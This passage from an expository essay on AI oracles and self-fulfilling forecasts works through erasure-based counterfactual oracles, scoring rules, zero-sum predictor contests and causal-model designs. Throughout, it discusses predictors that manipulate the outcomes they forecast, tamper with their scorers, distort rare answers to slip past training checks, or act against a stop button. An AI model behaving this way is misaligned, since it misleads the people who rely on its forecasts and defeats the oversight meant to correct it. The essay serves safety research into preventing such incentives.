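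The erasure-conditional prediction and the self-confirming prediction are the two ends of one interval. The investor can now tell the two companies apart, which she couldn't do from the figure of 10.5 alone. The second company, with a baseline of 10.5 and a weaker response to forecasts, gets the single point 10.5. The first company's interval has a width of 4.5, which is the difference that Armstrong proposed as a sign of possible manipulation.

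This makes her prediction less precise, because the part of the interval from 6 to 7.8 covers only the case in which the investors learn nothing. If they adopt any figure in the interval, profits will be between 7.8 and 10.5.

The founder loses more. Heitzig sets her baseline at 0.4, below the tipping point of 0.8, so repeated correction leads down to 0.1. Under the conditions of his theorem, the oracle would report "0.1 to 0.4". He also works through a version in which vague answers unsettle her, which breaks the last condition. The answer is then every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus isolated points up to 0.40. Neither answer includes 0.9. Heitzig defends the omission by arguing that someone who honestly starts from the baseline would never arrive there. But if the oracle announced 0.9, her chance of success would immediately become 0.9. If she instead reads "0.1 to 0.4" and acts on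 the midpoint, 0.25, her chance by Heitzig's formula is about 0.18, less than half the 0.4 she would have had without asking.

For people who dislike this, Heitzig has a second rule that reports the smallest solution containing the baseline and every self-confirming value. For the founder that is "0.1 to 0.9", which tells her very little, though it has the merit of favouring none of the three answers. He calls the choice between the rules a real modelling decision. The designers make it instead of the oracle, as he intended, and their choice affects the answer the founder gets.

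### Letting audited software choose

Bengio and colleagues keep the choice but make it in a part of the system that people can inspect. One part, the Predictor, estimates probabilities, including the probability of an event if the system releases a particular figure q. It treats the release as an intervention, so each such question has an ordinary, non-circular answer, and we can trace the whole reaction function by asking about many values of q. The training procedure never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its released answers. Separate software, the Scaffold, then looks for a q that equals the Predictor's estimate given that the system releases q.

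If there are several self-confirming predictions, the Scaffold selects among them by explicit criteria that people have audited. If there are none, it can release the figure with the smallest remaining gap. According to Heitzig, the suggested criteria include calibration measures and a preference for the candidate with the lower predicted probability of harm. Under that preference, the Scaffold would give the founder 0.9 if the auditors counted a failed company as a harm.

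This serves her better than "0.1 to 0.4", but someone has to specify what counts as harm, which Bengio and colleagues call a very difficult normative question and leave open. Heitzig offers his smallest set as a criterion that needs no such judgment. He concedes that it doesn't quite fit the Scaffold, because the Scaffold releases one output and his rule produces a set.

### Why a score for accuracy can miss the self-confirming answer

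It would be simpler to reward the predictor for accuracy on the forecasts that people read, but proper scoring rules don't guarantee that it will find a self-confirming one, as we saw in the example of the company with the volatile share price. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper in which McCarthy explicitly assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the event, and most work on scoring rules since then has relied on that assumption. Chan (2022) dropped it in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* and found that proper rules can reward an expert for manipulating the world.

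Suppose an event has probability f(x) = 0.3 + 0.25(x − 0.3) after a forecast of x, so that 0.3 is the only self-confirming forecast. Announcing 0.3 gives an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Announcing 0.2 lowers the real probability to 0.275 and gives an average squared error of 0.275 × 0.725 + 0.075² = 0.205, the lowest possible. A predictor that minimizes this error therefore reports a figure 0.075 below the real probability, because a rarer event is easier to predict.

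Oesterheld and colleagues put a limit on how far this can go. In general, the error is at most the strength of the forecast's influence, times how much the score gains from a more predictable world, divided by how sharply the rule punishes a false report. For a yes-or-no question with a squared-error score this reduces to

|x − f(x)| ≤ L × |x − ½|,

where L is the steepest slope of f. In the example that is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, exactly the amount of the misreport. Influence that is weak enough does little damage, then, and forecasts near one half are safer than confident ones.

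They also simulated questions with five possible outcomes and randomly generated linear reaction functions, and got results for 948 of them. The best-scoring report was an average straight-line (Euclidean) distance of 0.100 from the true probabilities and 0.152 from the self-confirming forecast. These are toy examples, but they weren't chosen to make the scoring rule look bad.

A better scoring rule helps only in part. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a proper scoring rule that makes the error as small as one likes, provided one knows a limit on how strongly forecasts influence outcomes. But the penalties under such a rule vary absurdly. A small misreport might cost a human expert millions of dollars near 2/3 but only a few cents near 1/2. For three or more outcomes, they prove that no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

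Oesterheld and colleagues have more success with changing how the predictor learns. It can treat the outcome of its last forecast as fixed, choose the best forecast for that outcome, and repeat. In the company example, the forecasts go from 6 to 7.8 to 8.88 and on toward 10.5. Under suitable conditions the process ends at a self-confirming forecast, and if there are several, the starting point determines which. Nothing in the procedure selects a forecast for its effects, which they count as a safety advantage. The conditions matter, because Armstrong's averaging predictor learned in much the same way and did not always reach a self-confirming forecast.

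### Two predictors with opposite interests

Rubi Hudson, one of Oesterheld's co-authors, later proposed using competition to remove the incentive. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers a decision maker who asks two or more predictors what would happen under each action she could take, and then takes the action that looks best. Each predictor is rewarded for its accuracy relative to the others, so one predictor's gain is another's loss.

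Suppose there are two predictors, and each receives its own score minus the other's. If one is honest, the other can at best tie, which it does by being honest too, whichever action the decision maker takes. It therefore gains nothing by steering her toward an action with a predictable result. The calmer market that led a lone predictor to announce 8 would improve both scores equally, so the difference between them would stay the same.

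The paper's main theorem establishes this, and another shows that only zero-sum competition can do it. In a toy environment, models trained against each other did not learn to manipulate outcomes, even where the environment rewarded manipulation. Competition also stopped manipulation in models that had already learned it, and did so faster and more thoroughly than removing the rewards for it. The cancellation seems to depend on the rivals having about equal information. A predictor with better information about one action would be more accurate than its rival about that action, and would benefit if the decision maker took it.

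Announcing a forecast is an action, so the founder could use the method too. She would ask both predictors how likely success is if she publishes 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, and score them only on their answers for the figure she publishes. If she occasionally picked a figure at random, they would have a further reason to be honest about figures she would otherwise never try. Since neither predictor gains from her decision, she could listen to both and publish 0.9.

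## The case that erasure is only a way of choosing training data

Hudson's contest changes how a predictor earns its reward, but Christiano and Wei Dai, who also writes about AI safety, explain erasure without a special reward or counterfactuals. Dai wrote in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that when Armstrong's device erases an answer, the case has just become a training example. The predictor learns from quarters in which nobody read its forecast, so nobody has to give it a theory of what would have happened otherwise. Because the company earns 6 on average in those quarters, the predictor learns to forecast 6, much as a weather model learns how often rain follows a falling barometer.

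### Labelling a few cases at random

Christiano came to the same procedure from a routine problem in machine learning. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, he describes the usual way to build a system, which is to collect examples, label them with the right answers, train on them, and then put the system to use. This can go wrong because the world changes and the examples become less relevant, or because the examples contain accidental patterns that don't hold elsewhere. The remedy is to keep collecting examples from the cases the system handles once it is in use. Labels are expensive, so people might label only a small random share of those cases.

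Christiano adds that the choice of which cases to label should come after the system has answered. He calls this *counterfactual oversight* because he had in mind systems that do what a person would have told them to do if consulted. Suppose a program approves expense claims, and a manager reviews one in a hundred. For every claim, the program makes the decision it predicts she would make. Dai pointed out that this is Armstrong's design applied to imitating a human, with the manager's decision in place of the company's profit.

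The manager can look at the claim, but she must not see the program's decision before she makes her own. Otherwise the program could influence the label it has to match. Dai also wants the system to keep learning so that it can adjust when the world changes, though he warns that it might perform very badly while it does.

### What random selection guarantees

Write z for everything the predictor can see when it answers, and let s = 1 if the device later selects the case for training. If selection is independent of z, then

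P(z | s = 1) = P(z | s = 0).

The predictor computes its answer from z before the device chooses whether to select the case. Any kind of answer, good or bad, is therefore equally likely in selected and unselected cases. Christiano concludes that a system that behaves well on the training cases must also behave well on the rest.

The device's selection should be unpredictable, because if it selected every hundredth question, a predictor that could count might answer those questions honestly and give any answer to the other 99 in each hundred. Christiano doubts that researchers would ever need a cryptographically secure random number generator to prevent this, but he finds it reassuring that such an extreme precaution is available and requires fairly few resources.

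The guarantee covers questions and answers, not what happens afterwards. The company still earns 6 in the selected quarters and 7.8 in the others. The guarantee is also weaker for rare behaviour, because the selected cases, though a fair sample, can easily miss it. If 1% of a predictor's answers are seriously misleading, the chance that 100 selected cases include none of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If only 0.1% are misleading, the chance is about 90%.

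### What it costs

If the device selects each case with probability e, collecting n training cases takes about n/e questions. Armstrong and O'Rorke's invented economy had 26 companies. If each reported four times a year, the predictor would answer 104 questions annually, and collecting 100 training cases would take this long:

| Chance of erasure | Questions needed | Time needed | Answers that users lose |
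|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 96 years | 1 in 100 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 9.6 years | 1 in 10 |
| 50% | 200 | 1.9 years | 1 in 2 |

Users who lose an answer may also try to get it back. Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect operators to want answers to all their questions, and so to ask the same thing again in other words. Suppose that in a share r of the selected quarters, investors rephrase the question, receive the same forecast x and read it. The average profit in the selected quarters is then

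(1 − r) × 6 + r × (4.2 + 0.6x),

and the predictor's forecast settles where x equals this average. If investors do this in a tenth of the selected quarters, the forecast is about 6.19. If they do it in half of them, it is about 7.29, and if they always do it, the forecast is 10.5, the self-confirming one. The device has gone on erasing answers throughout, but the training labels no longer come from quarters in which nobody read a forecast.

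### What the trained system's answer means

Suppose no such leak occurs and the predictor has learned to forecast the erased cases well. People who read its forecast of 6 can then, on average, take it to mean "about 6 if the device had erased this", because the erased forecasts are a fair sample of all its forecasts.

Training on old records would not justify that reading. A predictor trained on the company's profits from before any forecasts existed might learn to forecast what happens when nobody reads its answer, or what actually happens, including any effect of its answer. The old records fit both rules equally well because they include no case where a forecast had an effect. Once people start reading the forecasts, the first rule gives 6, while the second gives a figure near 10.5.

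Random erasure distinguishes between these rules. A predictor following the second rule forecasts what actually happens, allowing for a 1% chance of erasure, and settles at about 10.4. Whenever the device erases its answer, the company earns 6 on average and the predictor gets a bad score. Enough bad scores will train it out of that rule. This is a real advantage over historical data, and Christiano and Dai's account explains it without any theory of counterfactuals.

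Scores on erased cases don't determine how the predictor arrives at 6. Hudson and Treutlein distinguish two properties that are easy to confuse. A predictor is *counterfactual* if its answers are about a world in which they have no influence. It is *consequence-blind* if it ignores the effects of its answers when it chooses them. A person who says whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight is talking about a fictional world, but may choose the answer that will impress their friends. Similarly, a predictor could answer questions about the unread case while choosing its answers for their effects on people who do read them.

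For the company, the combinations look like this:

| | Ignores the effects of its answer | Takes the effects into account |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts the unread case | 6 | 6, or a different figure if that would bring easier questions later |
| Forecasts the actual world | 7.8, if it assumes that a simpler program will publish 6 | 8 in the volatile market, which gives the best expected score |

A consequence-blind predictor of the actual world models a machine that publishes forecasts, but doesn't identify that machine as itself. To predict the machine's forecast, it may have to model a predictor that models another predictor, and so on. This regress can still end in a self-confirming forecast. Assuming that a simpler program publishes the forecast stops the regress at the first step.

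Hudson and Treutlein argue that a counterfactual predictor is safer only to the extent that it is also consequence-blind. A predictor that optimizes its accuracy over all the questions it will ever answer has an incentive to bring about a rapid stream of easy ones. One that minimizes its total error has an incentive to stop people from asking questions. Either aim could lead it to distort the forecasts that people read. Training discourages frequent distortion, because a distorted answer lowers the predictor's score whenever the device erases it. But a predictor that distorted one answer in a thousand would probably get through 100 training cases without being caught.

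One reason for optimism is that training may favour a predictor that truthfully reports its estimate over one that maximizes its score, because the truthful predictor is simpler. Both have to compute the estimate, but the score-maximizing predictor also has to work out which report would score best, and on training cases this extra step doesn't change its report. This is a guess about what training tends to find.

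### Knowing that people will read the answer

A predictor might also answer 6 because it has a false picture of the world, in which nobody ever reads its forecasts. It would then be trying to forecast the actual quarter but getting the circumstances wrong. A predictor with a *counterfactual objective* has an accurate picture of the world, including its readers, but its task is to forecast the erased case. Both predict 6 every quarter, so their scores cannot show which one a designer has built.

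Hudson and Treutlein would prefer a machine with no idea that it can affect the world, because it would be much easier to keep from doing harm. They admit that such a machine is hard to produce. Designers would have to find and remove the part of the system that represents its own role, or censor the training data so thoroughly that the system could never infer that role, perhaps even from the fact that machines can make predictions. Training a counterfactual objective is easier, and random erasure is one way to do it.

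Armstrong's coin example still gives a reason to prefer the objective, since learning more does not change how such a predictor answers. But learning more could also give the predictor the accurate picture of its readers that it would need to manipulate them, so the safety of Armstrong's version depends on the predictor having no aim beyond the erased case.

### Turner's objection

Dai at first thought that training on erased cases made manipulation impossible, because the automatic scorer only measures the distance between the answer and the label. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that the scorer is a physical device in the same world as the predictor, so the predictor might be able to influence it. Even if the scorer were harder to tamper with, people would still be running a system that was "looking for ways to hurt you". Dai asked whether these precautions at least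 made the risk much smaller.

Christiano replied that gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, does not optimize for tampering. After each training case, gradient descent slightly adjusts the network's parameters in the direction that would have brought the answer closer to the label. The calculation treats the label as a fixed number and leaves out how a different answer might have changed the label or the scorer, so training does not reinforce parameters for causing such a change. Christiano conceded that a predictor that tampered its way to a perfect score would receive no further corrections. He regarded this as a problem of *inner alignment*, the question of whether a trained system pursues the objective it was trained on.

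His point about gradient descent applies equally to training on forecasts that people have read. In that setting, holding the outcome fixed leads to self-confirming predictions, as Treutlein and Hudson state in the title of *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. In the volatile market, gradient descent on read cases would move the predictor towards 10.5, rather than the 8 that scores best, and gradient descent on erased cases would move it towards 6. Treating the label as fixed removes the incentive to calm the market, and erasure then determines whether the labels describe a world in which people read the forecast.

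Dai changed his mind in two steps. He first accepted that training might produce a predictor that tries to lower the number the scorer reports, when the designers wanted one that tries to reduce the real distance between answer and label. The two behave identically until one has a chance to tamper, so telling them apart would require something besides observing their behavior, such as inspecting their internals. He thought solving this problem would answer Turner completely.

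Dai then noticed that a predictor can also reduce the real distance by changing the label. If it has predicted 6, it could try to make the company earn 6. The designers would therefore need a predictor that minimizes the real distance while "pretending that it has no causal influence on the training label". Dai called this a rather unnatural kind of agent and wondered whether training could produce one. He added a note to his original post saying he had changed his mind.

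Another commenter, Ofer, showed that much depends on the training method. Suppose the designers replace all of the predictor's parameters with random ones after every failed forecast and leave them alone after every success. Each decision depends only on the latest forecast. Yet the parameters that last will be ones that keep producing successful forecasts, including any that do so by making later questions easier. Christiano replied that this method optimizes total performance, while most common methods are known to optimize performance within each episode, at least roughly. Ofer agreed that his example does not apply to gradient descent, but thought it might apply to evolutionary methods.

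Evan Hubinger, who also works on AI alignment, was less reassured about gradient descent. He thought training might more easily find a predictor that optimizes for later episodes than one that stops optimizing at an artificial boundary. Neither he nor Dai had an experiment to settle this, but Dai doubted it for a predictor trained on single questions, because each correction should push the predictor further towards optimizing for the current question.

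### Keeping consequences out of training

In Ofer's example, what happens after each answer helps determine which parameters training keeps. Bengio and colleagues want to rule this out for every part of the training process. They fix the dataset before training begins and train their Predictor to give the probabilities that follow from that dataset and a broad set of starting assumptions. Training is *consequence-invariant* if the effects of the Predictor's released answers never influence which Predictor the training selects.

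Designers often save several versions of a system during training and keep the best, but under this rule they may not choose the version whose answers worked out best in use. They may record what happened after a release and include it in a larger dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary evidence about the world, and they may not use it in the current run.

Bengio and colleagues also give a formal test, which uses symmetries of the future. In their example of the marker on a line, left and right are mirror images, and the starting assumptions favour neither. Consequence-invariant training must treat any Predictor and its mirror image alike. The ideal Predictor that it aims for must itself be symmetric. If b(z) is the amount by which its forecast of a step to the right exceeds one half when the marker is at z, then

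b(−z) = −b(z).

A Predictor that always announces 3/4 fails this test, because b is 1/4 everywhere. A Predictor that steers the marker towards +10 from both sides also fails. But a Predictor that announces 1/4 to the right of zero and 3/4 to the left passes, and it steers the marker to zero. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and add that their protection depends on how many such symmetries the world contains. They also say the requirement is hard to check by watching what a system does, although they think designers could build a training objective that satisfies it by definition.

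Their safety argument needs more than this requirement. For a given kind of harm, let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, before training has favoured some over others. Let C be the most that training can multiply that share. Then

P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny for harms that require many coordinated false answers, and expect C to be modest because training has no signal that points towards harm. The inequality follows from their definitions and assumptions, but they argue only informally that C and R are small, and nobody has measured either for a real system.

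If the argument holds, people can read every answer and don't have to wait for erasures, because the Predictor never had an incentive to influence them. But they would lose the regular check that erased cases provide, and the Predictor would learn about changes in the world only when someone retrains it.

This Predictor can forecast the effects of its answers even though it has no stake in them. It should predict that the company will earn 7.8 when asked to assume that the system releases a forecast of 6, and 6 when asked to assume that the system releases nothing. Armstrong's predictor predicts 6 because its training labels came from quarters in which nobody read its answer. This Predictor predicts 6 only if its causal model of the market is right and the question specifies that the system releases nothing.

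## The case for defining the counterfactual inside a causal model

Nobody erases the answers of a Predictor that learns from a fixed dataset, so it has to use a causal model to work out what would happen if an answer went unread. Some researchers see this as an advantage. If the model describes how a forecast affects its readers, one can remove that influence inside the model and compute what follows, while every real answer still reaches the person who asked.

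A *causal graph* has a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. For the company, arrows run from the forecast, x, to what investors see, and from there to the profit, F. Another arrow runs to the profit from the company's underlying strength, B, which is what it earns if nobody reads a forecast. Let r be 1 if people read the forecast and 0 if they don't. The rule of the invented economy is then

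F = B if r = 0, and F = 0.7B + 0.6x if r = 1.

Suppose, as before, that B is equally likely to be 4 or 8. Setting r = 0 gives a profit of 4 or 8, so the expected profit is 6. Setting r = 1 and x = 6 gives a profit of 6.4 or 9.2, for an expected profit of 7.8. The rule for r = 0 doesn't use the forecast, so calculating the expected profit of 6 involves no loop.

A model that cuts the arrow from the forecast to the investors also needs to specify what the investors see instead. If the modeller leaves a zero in the arrow's place, the model treats it as a forecast of zero and gives 4.2.

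### Two copies of the world

To compute what would have happened in a particular quarter, one needs a model of the actual quarter and another of the hypothetical one. In *Counterfactual Probabilities*, Balke and Pearl (2013) explain this method, which they had introduced in 1994, with an example. When Ann goes to a party, Bob goes 90% of the time, and when she stays away, he stays away 90% of the time. Tonight both are absent, and the question is whether Bob would have come if Ann had.

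If Bob sometimes misses parties because he is ill, the answer is 90%. But suppose that when Ann attends, Bob stays away only if he is angry with her, and that when he is angry he does the opposite of whatever she does. Ann stayed away tonight, so an angry Bob would have come. He didn't come, so he isn't angry, and the answer is 100%. Both explanations predict the same attendance figures but give different answers to the counterfactual question. From those figures alone, Balke and Pearl's constraints place the answer between 89% and 100%.

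Their solution is a *twin network*, which *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) describes. It contains two copies of the causal model, one for the actual world and one for the counterfactual world. The copies share only their background causes, such as Bob's mood, which must be the same in both worlds. One enters the observations in the actual copy, makes the hypothetical change in the counterfactual copy, and calculates the result.

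In one quarter, people read a forecast of 6 and the company earned 9.2. Entering those figures in the actual copy fixes B at 8, and the counterfactual copy, with the same B but r = 0, gives a profit of 8. If we enter no observations, B could be 4 or 8, and the counterfactual copy gives an average profit of 6. The same pair of graphs therefore produces both the advance estimate and the figure for this quarter.

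A twin network compares only two worlds, but *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) describes an extension with any number of copies, all sharing the same background causes. With a third copy, we could add that the company would have earned 11.9 in that quarter if people had read a forecast of 10.5.

### A diagram of Armstrong's predictor

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses a twin network to represent Armstrong's design. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that also marks what a system chooses and what it gets rewarded for.

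They start with a predictor that is rewarded for the accuracy of forecasts people have read. In the causal model, an arrow runs from its answer to the state of the world, because people act on the answer, and another runs from there to the reward. The predictor can therefore increase its reward by changing the world. In their example, it forecasts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. If people trust the forecast enough, the company goes bankrupt and the predictor receives full reward.

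The causal diagram for Armstrong's predictor contains two copies of the world. In the actual copy, the answer affects the state of the world. In the counterfactual copy, it doesn't, because nobody reads it. The reward depends on the answer and the counterfactual state. An arrow leads from the answer to the actual state, but no arrow leads from there to the reward. The predictor can still influence people, since they read the 6 and the company earns 7.8, but this influence doesn't change its reward.

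Everitt and colleagues point out that such a diagram is accurate only if it has a path from one variable to another exactly when changing the first from outside could affect the second. If a technician reads the stored answers and trades on them, the counterfactual copy needs an arrow from the answer to the profit, and the incentive returns.

The diagram shows which state the reward should depend on, but not what that state turns out to be. Armstrong finds out by erasing some answers and waiting, and the alternative is to compute it.

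### Erasing the answer only in a simulation

Koen Holtman's variant of the design, in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, takes the second approach. It distinguishes a *learning world* from a *planning world*. The learning world is the real world, where the system displays answers on a screen, people react, and the system records what happens. The system uses these records to learn a function L that predicts how the world changes from one step to the next.

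The planning world is a simulation that the system builds from L and the current state of the world. In this simulation the screen is always blank. The system looks for the answer that best matches what happens in the simulation, then displays that answer on the real screen.

When asked about the company, the system simulates a quarter in which investors see a blank screen. The company earns 4 in half of the simulations and 8 in the other half, so the best answer under squared error is 6.

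Holtman uses the same method for other safety devices. One of his agents has a stop button that works in the real world but has no effect in its planning world, so the agent has no direct reason to prevent people from pressing it. In each case, the designer deliberately makes the planning world inaccurate in one respect.

Users gain a good deal from Holtman's system because it withholds no answers. Armstrong's device has to withhold some, and if erasures are rare, it may need decades to collect enough of them. Withholding answers matters most for warnings, since few people would want a device to delete one in every hundred dam-failure forecasts.

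### Asking on the assumption of deletion

With a sufficiently general predictor, users could include the erasure in the question. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain what it observes without pursuing goals. One part generates theories about the world, and another uses them to estimate the probability of an answer given a question and its context. The investor could ask how likely an event is, assuming that someone deletes the system's answer immediately.

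Bengio and colleagues also describe how this can go wrong. A conditional probability is a ratio, in this case

P(profit above 7 | deleted) = P(profit above 7 and deleted) / P(deleted).

If the system's data rule out anyone ever deleting an answer, the numerator and denominator of the ratio are both zero. A reported probability q then has to satisfy only q × 0 = 0, which is true for every number. The company's profit exceeds 7 half the time when nobody reads a forecast, so the useful answer is 0.5, but the training objective would not favor it over any other answer.

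Bengio and colleagues worry that a system with a hidden aim could use this freedom to choose whichever answer has effects that serve that aim. A predictor choosing among the bank's three self-confirming forecasts has much the same freedom, which the assumption of deletion was supposed to remove.

A premise that is merely very unlikely also causes errors. Suppose the system gives deletion a probability of one in a billion, and the correct ratio is 0.5 billionths divided by 1 billionth. If the system overestimates the numerator by 0.4 billionths, its estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If a device erased one answer in a hundred, the same error would change the estimate by 0.00000004.

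Bengio and colleagues suggest rejecting questions whose premise is too improbable. This would block the unreliable answers, but if people always read what the system says, it might also block every question that assumes deletion. They also suggest asking a second copy of the system whether releasing the first copy's answer would cause harm. This check could keep a dangerous answer from readers, but it could not correct an arbitrary one.

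Real erasures solve the problem more directly, because deletion then has a positive probability and the data include examples of it. Another solution is to intervene in a causal model instead of conditioning on a premise. Intervening replaces the usual causes of r with a fixed value, which avoids dividing by P(deleted). One can set r = 0 in the company's equation even if r has been 1 in every quarter so far. But the equation must already include a rule for r = 0, and the modeler needs some basis for that rule.

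### What the modeller has to assume

Suppose people have read every forecast about the company so far, and a learning system has correctly worked out that its profit averages 4.2 + 0.6x. Several rules for the unread case are compatible with this:

| Assumption about a quarter with no forecast | Expected profit |
|---|---|
| The company earns its baseline, as in Armstrong and O'Rorke's economy | 6 |
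| Investors act as if the forecast were zero | 4.2 |
| Investors treat last year's profit, say 10, as the forecast | 10.2 |

All three models fit the records equally well, and another thousand quarters in which people read the forecast would not help to choose between them. Sixteen quarters in which the forecast is erased would probably be enough, because if B is equally likely to be 4 or 8, their average typically falls within about 0.5 of the true mean. That is close enough to distinguish a mean of 6 from one of 4.2 or 10.2.

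Balke and Pearl could narrow down the answer about Bob because the attendance figures covered parties with Ann and parties without her. If someone reads every forecast, there are no figures for what happens when a forecast goes unread, so the data alone can't narrow down that outcome.

Holtman acknowledges this difficulty. His system must predict what people do when they see a blank screen, but its records contain no examples of this. He describes Armstrong's random erasures as a kind of exploration, the machine-learning term for trying an action to find out what it does. He also suggests learning from cases where people received an answer to a different question. For example, an investor who reads a forecast about a shipping firm learns as little about our company as one who sees a blank screen.

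This substitute is reasonable if a missing forecast has no effect of its own. If investors panic when a forecast they expected doesn't appear, quarters when they weren't expecting one are a poor guide. Holtman requires only that L approximate the real world well enough by some standard, such as a benchmark test. Any of the three models in the table could score well on a benchmark made up of cases in which people read the forecast.

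The figure of 8 for a particular quarter depends on the further assumption that all the background causes are independent of one another. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026), which concerns a programming language for reasoning about probabilities, criticises twin networks for relying on this "strong and untestable cross-world assumption". If the company earned 9.2 because that quarter's readers were unusually excitable, and excitable readers tend to appear when the company is weak, then 8 is too high. Erasures can test the average of 6, but they cannot directly test the 8, because nobody can observe the same quarter both with and without a forecast.

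### A forecast for each response

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (October 2025), Philip Boeken, Onno Zoeter and Joris Mooij also use a causal graph, but they leave the forecast in place and condition on how people respond to it. Climate scientists already make forecasts of this kind when they predict a future temperature for each of several pollution scenarios.

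The main example is an epidemic. A forecaster announces the probability x that there will be many cases. If x is above one half, officials impose social distancing, and there are few cases. Otherwise they do nothing, and there are many. A forecast above one half therefore makes the real probability 0, and any other forecast makes it 1, so no forecast is correct.

Now suppose the forecaster announces two probabilities of many cases, one for each policy. The probability is 1 if officials do nothing and 0 if they impose distancing. Officials read both forecasts and impose distancing because its probability is lower, and there are few cases. The forecast for distancing has come true. The forecast for doing nothing is also correct, because that policy would have led to many cases.

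Officials learn more from the pair than they would from an erasure-conditional prediction. Suppose that without any forecast they would have imposed distancing anyway, after seeing the hospital figures. The probability of many cases given erasure is then 0, and they can't infer from it what would happen if they did nothing.

We can treat the company in the same way. For simplicity, we assume that its baseline is exactly 6 and that a forecast affects its profit only through the extra business that investors and customers bring. If they bring a, the company earns 4.2 + a. They bring 0.6x after a forecast of x, and must bring 1.8 after silence, since the company then earns 6.

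| Extra business, a | When it occurs | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | Nobody reads a forecast | 6 |
| 3.6 | People read a forecast of 6 | 7.8 |
| 6.3 | People read a forecast of 10.5 | 10.5 |

A predictor can publish the whole list, and every line remains true after people read it. The predictor can also learn the formula 4.2 + a from quarters in which people read forecasts, provided someone measures a. For the unread case, it then only has to find out how much business comes in when nobody reads a forecast.

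### When the response is enough

This works only if the forecast has no further effect once we know the response. Boeken and colleagues call this condition *forecast-invariance*. If Y is the outcome, A the response and F now stands for the forecast itself, then

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A).

In a causal graph, the response has to block every route by which the forecast could be connected with the outcome. If we know only the graph, this is provably the exact condition under which a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist. When the condition fails, a correct forecast may still exist, as the company's self-confirming forecast of 10.5 shows, but the graph doesn't guarantee one.

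Giving a separate forecast for each policy fails if the forecast also affects the outcome by some other route. Suppose the forecaster announces a high probability of many cases under a policy of doing nothing, and frightened people voluntarily stay at home. The epidemic then subsides without official action, so the forecast for doing nothing is self-defeating, as the single forecast was. The forecaster can fix this by including people's behaviour in the response and announcing four probabilities, one for each combination of policy and behaviour. But each further yes-or-no response doubles the number of forecasts, so ten responses would require 1,024.

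A hidden common cause of the response and the outcome also breaks forecast-invariance. Officials might impose distancing either because the forecast is high or because they have private evidence of a dangerous new variant. If they impose it after a low forecast, they must have seen such evidence, so a high case count is more likely than if the forecast had been high. The probability of a high case count given distancing therefore depends on the forecast. Boeken and colleagues concede that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

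Even where it holds, an ordinary scoring rule can reward a false forecast. In an example they adapt from earlier work, one option succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%. Suppose the options are treatments, and a doctor chooses whichever has the higher forecast. If the predictor gives the true probabilities, she chooses the better treatment, and the predictor's average squared error is 0.25. If it instead forecasts that the better treatment works only 20% of the time, she chooses the other one, and the predictor's error falls to about 0.19, because a 25% chance is easier to predict than a 50% chance. Nobody discovers that the forecast was false, because nobody receives the better treatment.

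Rewarding the predictor according to how many patients recover would remove the reason to lie, but it would also give the predictor a stake in what happens to them. Alternatively, the doctor could choose at random some of the time and weight each score by the inverse of the probability that she would choose that treatment. If she gives one treatment to a tenth of her patients, the scores for those patients are multiplied by ten. The predictor then gains nothing by steering her, as long as every treatment has some chance of being chosen. In the epidemic, officials would occasionally have to impose or lift distancing by lottery.

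## Does conditioning on an erasure say what would have happened?

If officials sometimes impose distancing by lottery, the policy no longer depends on the state of the epidemic, so they can see what distancing does. Armstrong needs his random draw for much the same reason. His predictor calculates the expected profit given erasure. When people have read the forecast, he treats that figure as what the company would have earned if they hadn't read it. Getting from the first claim to the second requires an argument.

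English marks the difference in its verbs. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is plainly true, because somebody shot Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is true only if there was a second gunman waiting. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, explains that in the "did" sentence we add the supposition to our evidence and still believe that Kennedy died, while in the "would have" sentence we change our model of the events and no longer assume that he died.

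Conditional probability seems to fit the "did" sentence. In *Counterfactual Probability*, Schultheis asks how confident we should be that a card is a diamond if it is red, and the natural answer is the proportion of red cards that are diamonds. A profit calculated given erasure therefore looks like an answer to "if the device erased the forecast, what did the company earn?", but Armstrong wants to know what the company would have earned if the device had erased the forecast.

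The way conditionals change tense gives Armstrong some support. Before a coin toss we can say "if it lands heads, you will win the bet", and after it lands tails we say "if it had landed heads, you would have won". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) uses this example to show how a conditional about the future becomes a counterfactual once its "if" part turns out to be false. Armstrong's prediction changes in the same way. Before the draw, we can say that the company will earn about 6 if the device erases the forecast. Afterwards, when everyone has the forecast, we can say that the company would have earned about 6 if the device had erased it. Whether the second sentence is as good as the first depends on what makes a counterfactual true.

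### The closest quarter without readers

Around 1970, the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed what is still the most popular account of when a counterfactual is true. They call each way the world could have gone a possible world. A counterfactual is true if its "then" part is true in the possible worlds closest to ours where its "if" part is true. Stalnaker's version uses a single closest world, whereas Lewis allowed ties and required the "then" part to be true in all the tied worlds.

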